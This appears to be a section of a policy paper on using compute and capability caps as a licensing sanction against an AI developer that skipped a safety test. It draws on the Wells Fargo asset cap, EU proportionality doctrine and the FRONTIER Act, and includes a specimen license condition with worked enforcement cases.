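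In 2020, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks made government-backed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Wells Fargo initially limited its share to $10 billion, though it received more than 170,000 expressions of interest in two days, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed Relaxes Wells Fargo Restrictions to Boost PPP*. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) then let the bank exclude these loans from the assets counted toward its cap. It did the same for a second relief program, once the bank and the Federal Reserve had agreed on how to treat the profits.

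Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the bank had to give its processing fees from the excluded loans to the Treasury or to an approved nonprofit that helped small businesses. The Federal Reserve (2020) said the change would last only as long as the programs did. This is a good model for an AI emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks in which a capped licensee could help hospitals repair their software. The regulator would exempt one named program, set an end date and take away the profit, so that the licensee had no financial reason to prolong the emergency. It would also need to forbid the licensee from using the exempt work to train its models.

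*The release criteria.* The cap would end once the bank had done the following:

1. It submitted plans to improve its board's oversight and its management of risk.
2. The Federal Reserve accepted the plans in writing.
3. The bank adopted the plans and carried them out, and an outside expert's review of the improvements was completed to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.
4. The Federal Reserve confirmed in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

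The bank also had to commission a later review of whether the improvements would last, but lifting the cap didn't depend on it. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first review, which suggests that both sides expected the cap to be fairly short. The cap lasted more than seven years, until the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025) ended it on 30 May 2025 and left the other requirements in force.

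The order's steps are clear, but it required "acceptable" plans without listing what would make them acceptable. Such wording gives a regulator a lot of leverage. But Wells Fargo had consented to the order and waived its right to challenge it in court, so no judge tested the wording. A licensee that fought its cap could cite *LabMD* against a release criterion that depended on the regulator's satisfaction. A regulator that wants this much discretion should get the licensee's consent or, if it can't, write criteria that an outsider could check.

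The cap on Wells Fargo's assets held. *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* reports that the bank had $1.895 trillion in assets at the end of 2018, 3% less than a year earlier. To comply, the bank pushed out $15 billion in deposits from other financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the bank's assets barely moved between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while its large competitors grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%.

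The cap's financial cost is harder to isolate. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports that net interest income, the bank's largest source of revenue, fell 18% in the second quarter of 2020, and that its finance chief estimated the fall might have been half as large without the cap. The article also reports that the bank had lost more than $200 billion in market value since 2018, but much of that loss came in 2020, when the pandemic was also hurting banks. Growth returned once the cap ended, and in January 2026 the bank reported that its assets had risen 11% in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap*.

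So a growth cap can restrain a huge company for years without closing it. It's less certain that the cap caused the improvements in management, because Wells Fargo was subject to many other regulatory orders at the same time. The cap also didn't restrain the rest of the industry.

Inflation gradually tightened the bank's limit, which was fixed in dollars, whereas a fixed compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, the compute cap loosens by a factor of about 2,200 over seven years.

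### Legal certainty and proportionality in the EU

Legal certainty is one of two general principles that European courts would apply to a cap. It requires that a rule imposing a burden on someone be clear and precise enough for that person to know what it demands and act accordingly. The Court of Justice applies this principle strictly when a breach carries a financial penalty. It is close to the American idea of fair notice, and the same provisions should satisfy both: a stated counting method, a fixed test protocol and a known date from which any change applies.

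Proportionality goes further than the American cases above, because it tests whether the cap is justified as well as whether it is clear. The measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and not excessively burdensome in relation to the aim. A provider could make the same argument under Article 93 of the AI Act, which allows only "necessary and appropriate" measures.

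A developer that skipped one safety test could argue that the Commission need only keep the untested model off the market until someone tests it. To defend a cap on future models, the Commission would have to show that the fault lay in the company's procedures and would probably recur. Two or three skipped tests would be much stronger evidence of this than one. The courts usually allow the Commission some latitude in technical judgements, but a cap with reviews on set dates and checkable criteria for lifting it would be much easier to defend than one that lasted until officials were satisfied.

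## Drafting the condition: a worked example

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July version from the US House of Representatives, is the fullest American text on restricting an AI developer. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model by emergency order. The section settles many procedural questions that a scaling cap also raises, though it is not itself a scaling cap.

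The bill has made little progress. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in mid-September. Lori Trahan's office released *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) a day later. No committee appears to have voted on the bill by early December.

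### What section 8 would allow

The Secretary could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part. An order could be limited to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. It would have to name the developer and the models, describe the dangerous conduct with "reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for ending the order. If the developer could remove the danger by some corrective action, the order would have to describe that action.

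An order binds the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The last group may include the directly owned subsidiaries that the bill's definition of "affiliate" omits.

The process starts with a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

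If both sides use all their time, the hearing decision arrives on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A decision on day 46 would be too late, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. The government's delay could therefore free the developer from the order. To avoid this, a license condition should stay in force until someone decides the case.

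The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets the order's criteria or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer an application for rescission within 14 days. Apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists. After that, the federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction, and a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order unless the court rules otherwise.

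Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and every day counts as a new violation. A person who willfully violates an order risks up to 10 years in prison.

### Why it would not work as a scaling cap

Section 8 requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which a skipped test seldom proves. The bill defines that term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material *risk* of great harm. The Secretary could argue that any such risk that exists now is "present", so "imminent" adds almost nothing. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word to add something. Both readings are plausible, and the power under Section 8 depends on which one a court adopts.

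An order must also name a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a cap has to restrain models that nobody has named yet, and often ones below that threshold. Even a model planned to reach 3 × 10^26 operations is arguably not a frontier model while its training is still at 5 × 10^25, although the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

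Keeping an order in force for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. Each renewal would need a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the developer could challenge in court.

Section 8 could invalidate a cap imposed under another law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the section as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes other restrictions unenforceable if they rest in substantial part on that ground, unless the law behind them expressly refers to section 8. If the bill passed, a regulator should therefore base a cap on the licensee's violation and not mention imminent catastrophe, or Congress should add an express reference to section 8 to the licensing statute.

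The text dated 22 July also contains a drafting error. Section 2 numbers its definitions (1) to (22), but other clauses cite them as lettered subsections. The definition of "frontier developer" relies on a compute figure in "subsection (l)", which section 2 doesn't have. Since l is the twelfth letter and paragraph (12) defines "frontier model", a court would probably work out what the drafters meant. But only a frontier developer can receive an emergency order, so a company facing penalties of $10 million a day has good reason to argue that nobody fits the definition. The same error affects the clauses on substantial modifications and on raising the compute threshold. Citing defined terms by name would have prevented it.

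### A specimen condition

The sample condition below is written for the developer that skipped its safety test. It assumes a statute that expressly allows caps on compute, chips, capability and use, as well as penalties as large as those in clause 11.

The licensee's best model, Model A, took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and learned from earlier models that took another 0.8 × 10^26, for a total of 2 × 10^26. Model A correctly answers 37% of the questions on a private hacking test. The licensee has 400,000 H100-equivalents, of which 250,000 serve customers.

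> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> Clause 1 (purpose). This condition is meant to keep the licensee from producing a model larger than Model A, or one above the Schedule 1 limit, until the licensee has shown that it tests every model before use. This clause creates no duties. The regulator may use it only to choose between reasonable readings of another clause, and that choice applies only to conduct after the licensee receives notice of it.

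Without the last two sentences, a regulator could treat the purpose as an extra prohibition and penalize conduct that no other clause mentions.

> Clause 2 (training cap). The group shall not train or acquire a model whose total under Annex A exceeds 2 × 10^26 operations. This limit falls by 5.6% on the first day of each month after the first. The limit on the day a run ends applies to that run. The group may also use up to 2 × 10^24 operations to repair Model A. "The group" means the licensee and every company, in any country, that it controls, that controls it, or that shares a controlling owner with it, directly or indirectly.

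The limit halves in a year, in line with the cautious estimate of algorithmic progress, and the total covers a model's whole lineage.

> Clause 3 (derived models). The total for a derived model includes the total for every model it derives from, counting each training run once. The group may leave out the teacher's total if the student's own training used less than 5% of that total and the student scores no more than 5 points above the teacher on the Schedule 1 test. This exception ends if the group uses the student to train another model.

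Annex A would define "derived" by the three tests proposed earlier, instead of by the phrase "in substantial part" in section 8(d)(3). The cap already allows for inherited compute, because Model A's own total includes its teachers' compute. The 5-point margin allows for test error, since a student exactly as good as its teacher would outscore it about half the time on a 500-question test.

> Clause 4 (chips). The group shall not have more than 400,000 H100-equivalents on any day. A chip counts if the group owns it, rents it or can decide what it runs, or if a contractor uses it to train a model for the group.

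This freezes the fleet at its present size.

> Clause 5 (capability test). The outside tester shall run the Schedule 1 test on a saved version after every 5 × 10^25 training operations, and on the finished model. No score is itself a violation. If the score exceeds 66.6%, the group shall stop training the model within 24 hours and use it only for tests. If that score is 73.4% or less, the tester shall ask 2,000 new questions within 14 days, and the stop ends if the new score is 70% or less. Otherwise, the regulator shall decide within 30 days, with written reasons, whether training may resume and on what terms. The stop continues until the regulator decides.

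The licensee breaks this clause only by skipping a test or failing to stop. The regulator's 30-day deadline matters because a stopped cluster is expensive. If the regulator misses the deadline, the licensee should be able to ask a court to order a decision. A real schedule would add one or two other dangerous abilities and a composite index.

> Clause 6 (internal use). Nobody may use a new model, except for safety tests, until the tester has filed its report and 90 days have passed since the licensee filed a hash of the model's weights with the auditor. The group shall not use more than 43 million H100-equivalent hours a month on work outside the exceptions in Annex B.

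The waiting period addresses the original violation most directly. The monthly allowance equals 15% of the fleet, or 60,000 chips. At 40% utilization, these chips need 96 days to reach 2 × 10^26 operations, so the allowance also acts as an annual company-wide compute cap. Annex B would list serving outside customers, detecting misuse, and running tests that the auditor controls.

> Annex A (counting, extract). Every operation the hardware performs to produce a model counts once, whatever the number format, except: (a) recalculation of intermediate results, if the licensee logged it during the run; (b) tests under the tester's control; (c) answers to outside customers, unless the group trains on them; (d) abandoned runs whose weights and outputs the model does not inherit.

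The annex lists what doesn't count, so everything else counts. A new training technique is therefore covered from its first day, whereas a list of included techniques would need an amendment for each new one. The full annex would also name the measuring instruments and specify the speed of one H100.

> Clause 7 (proof). The regulator shall find a breach of clause 2 if one estimate exceeds the limit by more than 15%, or if two independent estimates exceed it. If the group has not kept the records needed for the second estimate, the first is enough. Chip time that the group cannot document counts at the chips' peak speed.

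The 15% is the guard band from the section on checking compliance. Counting undocumented chip time at peak speed makes it risky to lose logs, since a cluster that ran at 40% utilization will appear to have done two and a half times the work it actually did.

> Clause 8 (advance rulings). The licensee may describe planned work and ask whether this condition allows it. One named office shall answer in writing within 14 days. If the description was true and complete, the answer binds the regulator until the office withdraws it by notice. If the office does not answer by then, the licensee shall treat the silence as a refusal and may challenge it in court at once.

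The US Internal Revenue Service already gives taxpayers rulings on transactions they are planning. A licensee should ask the regulator early, because leaving 60,000 chips idle for 14 days costs about $40 million at $2 per chip per hour. Treating the regulator's silence as permission would save the licensee money, but it would also reward the licensee for sending its hardest questions when the office was busiest. The regulator should publish its answers, with trade secrets removed, so that other licensees can rely on the same interpretation.

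> Clause 9 (amendment). The regulator may change an annex or schedule on 60 days' notice, with reasons. It may lower the clause 2 limit faster than clause 2 provides only after a review finds that algorithmic efficiency has more than doubled in a year. In an emergency, either change may take effect at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the regulator completes the ordinary procedure. No change applies to training already done.

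In 60 days, the licensee's research chips can perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the licensee could complete much of a large run under the old rules. The emergency procedure exists for that case. A licensee could fairly complain that 30 days is too short for a proper review, but a longer period would let the regulator govern through emergency measures.

> Clause 10 (release). The regulator shall double the clause 2 limit within 14 days of proof that, over 12 consecutive months, (a) the licensee finished at least two new models, and the tester filed its report on each new model before anyone used it; and (b) the licensee's systems blocked all 60 of the auditor's unannounced attempts to run an untested model on them. The monthly reductions then end. The limit doubles again each time a finished model scores 66.6% or less on the Schedule 1 test. After the third doubling, this condition ends.

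An outsider can check both facts, but could not check whether the plans in the Wells Fargo order were "acceptable". If the controls failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be under 5%. The 12-month period also sets a minimum length for the sanction, and a regulator that wanted a milder sanction could shorten the period.

> Clause 11 (penalties). The group shall not use, sell or share a model that breaches clause 2, or train another model from it, and shall move its weights to storage that the auditor controls. The licensee shall pay the larger of (a) $10 million for each day the group used the model or trained it above the limit, and (b) twice the sum of the model's revenue and the rental price of the chips that trained it. For a breach of any other clause, the licensee shall pay up to $10 million a day.

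Suppose the licensee trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips and sells access for 100 days at $20 million a day. A penalty of $10 million a day, charged for the 58 days of training above the limit and the 100 days of sales, comes to $1.58 billion, less than the $2 billion in revenue. Under clause 11, the licensee would owe $5.1 billion. Charging twice the gain makes a breach unprofitable on average if the regulator catches at least half of all breaches. The clause includes the rental price to cover models that the licensee keeps to itself, which earn no revenue. A company presumably expects a model to be worth at least what it cost to train.

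Taking the model away may deter a developer more than the fine does, because a developer with patient investors can pay $5 billion but gains nothing from a model it can't use.

### Four cases

Each case assumes that the clause 2 limit is still 2 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose a run ends 8% over the limit. The chips' counters show 2.16 × 10^26 operations, while the model formula gives 1.99 × 10^26. The figures differ because the licensee recalculated about a quarter of the forward pass to save memory. If the licensee logged the recalculation during the run, Annex A excludes it and there is no breach. If it kept no log, the recalculation counts. The regulator then finds a breach because both the counter total and an independent estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 from cloud bills exceed the limit, even though neither passes the 15% guard band.

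The licensee's best argument is that recalculation made the model no more capable, so the licensee should keep the model and receive a small penalty for poor records. This argument has some merit, and a regulator might accept it if the auditor can reconstruct the recalculation by rerunning part of the job. The regulator still has the stronger case under the text, since the licensee knew that the exclusion depended on a log.

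Suppose the licensee distills Model A, an old model, into a small student, using 10^24 operations. The student scores 35% on the hacking test, so the exception in clause 3 applies, and the licensee may sell it once the waiting period ends. The licensee then has the student write 2 billion tokens for a new model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. This ends the exception, and the new model's total of 3.51 × 10^26 operations clearly breaches the condition.

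The licensee can argue that counting all of Model A's training is disproportionate, because the new model's own training was smaller than Model A's total and Model A contributed only 2 billion tokens, about 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. An American court would probably enforce the clause anyway, because its meaning is plain and the licensee could have asked for a ruling. A European court might hesitate to enforce it because it would apply proportionality.

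*A new algorithm that doubles capability.* The licensee finds a better training method. After 10^26 operations, half the clause 2 limit, a saved version of the model scores 74% on the hacking test, twice Model A's score. The run does not breach clause 2, but clause 5 requires the licensee to stop training within a day. The regulator then has 30 days to decide what to do. It could let the run finish and restrict the model to approved network defenders, or keep the run stopped while it reviews the clause 2 limit. The licensee has not violated the license and faces no penalty.

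The licensee will argue that it obeyed every limit and is losing the benefit of a lawful discovery, while uncapped rivals may find the same method within months. This is the strongest argument in any of the four cases. The best answer is that the licensee lost the regulator's trust by skipping this kind of test, but that answer weakens as the stop gets longer. If the new method had doubled the model's skill at tax work but left its hacking score at 37%, a schedule with only the hacking test would not have stopped the run.

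*Training moved abroad.* A sister company in another country rents 60,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days and trains a model. The licensee already has 400,000, so the group exceeds the clause 4 limit on each of the 60 days, and the rental invoices prove it. The sister company refuses to hand over its training logs, citing local secrecy law. At 40% utilization, the chips would have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is within the cap. Clause 7 counts them at peak speed, which gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations and also breaches clause 2.

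The licensee's best argument is that the regulator has no power over a separate company abroad, and that the licensee can't force its sister company to break local law. American courts also presume that a federal statute doesn't apply to conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so. The regulator can reply that the condition binds the licensee, which accepted the license on terms that cover its whole group. The statute should say this expressly, and the regulator should get a written promise of access from the parent company before issuing the license. Without either, the finding on chips would probably be safer than the finding on training compute.

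### Precise rules and broad standards

A one-sentence cap could replace all of this. The table applies two such caps to the same cases. One is a precise rule, "The licensee may not train a model with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP." The other is a broad standard, "The licensee may not materially advance its models' capabilities."

| Case | Precise rule alone | Broad standard alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8% over on the chips' counters | Unclear, since the rule doesn't say whether recalculation counts | Depends on how much better the new model is |
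| New model taught by the student | Lawful if only its own training counts | Experts dispute how much it improved |
| Algorithm that doubles the hacking score | Lawful | Probably a breach, with a penalty for a discovery |
| Training by a sister company | Probably lawful, since the licensee trained nothing | Unclear whose models count |

The precise rule fails mostly by permitting too much, because a licensee that knows the exact limit can plan around it. The broad standard covers more of the conduct that worries the regulator, but the licensee can contest almost every application of it, and a court that followed *LabMD* might refuse to enforce it at all.

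There is a serious case for the standard. Writing a detailed rule takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile when thousands of companies have to follow it. But one licensee may finish only a few large runs a year, so judging each run separately could take a regulator less work than drafting 11 clauses and their annexes. A long text also has more places for mistakes, such as the FRONTIER Act's missing subsection.

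But litigation over a disputed standard can take years, and a frontier model may be out of date in months. If the licensee keeps using the model during the lawsuit, it gets most of the benefit even if it loses. If a judge orders it to stop, it loses most of the model's value even if it later wins. Rules that both sides can apply before a run starts avoid many of these lawsuits.

The specimen uses precise rules for anything that carries a penalty and allows judgement in decisions about the future, such as whether a stopped run may resume. The purpose clause covers gaps between the rules. Suppose the licensee improves Model A by calculating changes to its weights directly from a formula, using very few operations, and argues that clause 2 doesn't apply because this isn't "training". The word can reasonably be read either way, but the regulator can rule that such editing is training because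 it could produce the kind of model that clause 1 describes. From then on, an edited version of Model A counts as a new model with Model A's full total, and the licensee can make further edits only within the repair allowance.

A loophole of this kind can work once, because the licensee keeps whatever it gained before the ruling. A harsher clause could penalize any step taken mainly to avoid the cap. But the regulator would then have to prove why engineers chose a method, and an honest licensee couldn't be sure that an efficient method would be allowed. Letting a loophole work once seems acceptable, particularly since the edited model still has to take the capability test before anyone may use it.
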